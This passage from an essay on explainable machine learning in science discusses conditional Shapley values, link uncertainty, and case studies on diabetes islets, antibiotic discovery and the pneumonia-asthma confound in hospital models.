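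This argument is convincing for causes and mechanisms. It leaves open how much we can learn from a model about patterns, since Oh and Jin do not count purely predictive regularities as structure. Oh summarises a 2024 proposal by Timo Freiesleben and colleagues for learning about such regularities. Each parameter in a simple physics model stands for something, such as a mass or a velocity, but a neural network's weights do not, so Freiesleben and colleagues study the behaviour of the whole model. They use quantities they call property descriptors, which include conditional versions of feature importance and Shapley values.

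The reason for using conditional quantities follows from a short calculation. Suppose the model returns the true average outcome for every kind of input, $f(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$. Averaging its outputs over people who share the known features $x_S$ then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$$

The left side describes the model, and the right side is the average outcome among real people with those features, so a calculation on the model estimates a pattern in the population. Marginal filling-in does not generally give such an estimate when features depend on one another.

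In the breakfast example, the conditional values for the ill patient who skipped breakfast are:

| What is known | Average outcome among such patients |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Blood reading | 0 |
| Breakfast | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

The table correctly shows that breakfast alone gives no information about the disease, and that breakfast and a reading of 0 together determine the diagnosis. The Shapley value of 1/2 averages the values for these two cases, and neither fact can be recovered from the average. A researcher who wants to learn about patients should therefore look at the separate values before combining them.

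These estimates inherit the model's errors. Retraining the model on new samples shows how much an estimate varies, but it will not reveal a bias that all the models share, such as one caused by unrepresentative patients. Even a perfect estimate would describe only an association, and the barometer would pass this test in both worlds. Freiesleben and colleagues' approach is therefore compatible with Oh and Jin's argument, since a model can support statistical conclusions but conclusions about causes require more than the model.

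Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that a lack of evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon, which Sullivan calls link uncertainty, is usually what limits our understanding, rather than the model's opacity. On this view, as Oh explains it, scientists can move from a possible explanation to an actual one without knowing everything about how the model works, as long as they gather enough evidence that it has picked up the real causes.

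Sullivan agrees with Oh and Jin on most of what matters here, though their views may look opposed. Oh and Jin point out that Sullivan's evidence comes from outside the model and its explanation, which confirms that the model and explanation are not enough by themselves. They leave open what kind of outside evidence would be enough. Sullivan at least suggests a direction, which is to test the causes themselves. For the barometer, it would be enough to lower the reading in a pressure chamber and see whether a storm follows.

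### Hypotheses from explanations, and how they fared

The diabetes study shows how much explanations can suggest without an experiment. Much research on type 2 diabetes focuses on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best of Klein and colleagues' networks relied more on two other types of cell and on nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain beta cells.

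Klein and colleagues quantified this observation as the distance between islets and fat cells. After adjusting for age, sex, body mass index and differences between groups of patients, they found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. Oh regards such results as genuine contributions to understanding how the disease develops. By the standard that Oh later set out with Jin, they support the hypothesis that substances from fat cells impair the islets. But the distances could also be shorter because diabetes alters the surrounding tissue, or because some other condition causes both diabetes and the shorter distances. An experiment that exposed healthy islets to fat cells could help decide between these possibilities.

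In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Felix Wong and colleagues measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, then trained neural networks on the results to predict the effects of about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising ones, they searched for the part of the molecule that accounted for the high prediction. They used these parts to propose classes of antibiotics, and went on to test compounds in experiments.

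Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in the proposed classes. Compounds from one class also reduced infections with drug-resistant bacteria in mice. The explanation led to a testable prediction about new molecules, and the evidence for it came from bacteria and mice rather than from the networks. The experiments confirm that molecules of this class work, but they do not show whether the networks' predictions depended on the chemical process by which the molecules work.

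In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described how models trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Their own model was simple enough to read directly, so there was no doubt about the explanation, and the pattern in the records was real. But the hypothesis it suggested, that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, was false. Doctors knew that hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have denied these patients the treatment that made the predictions correct.
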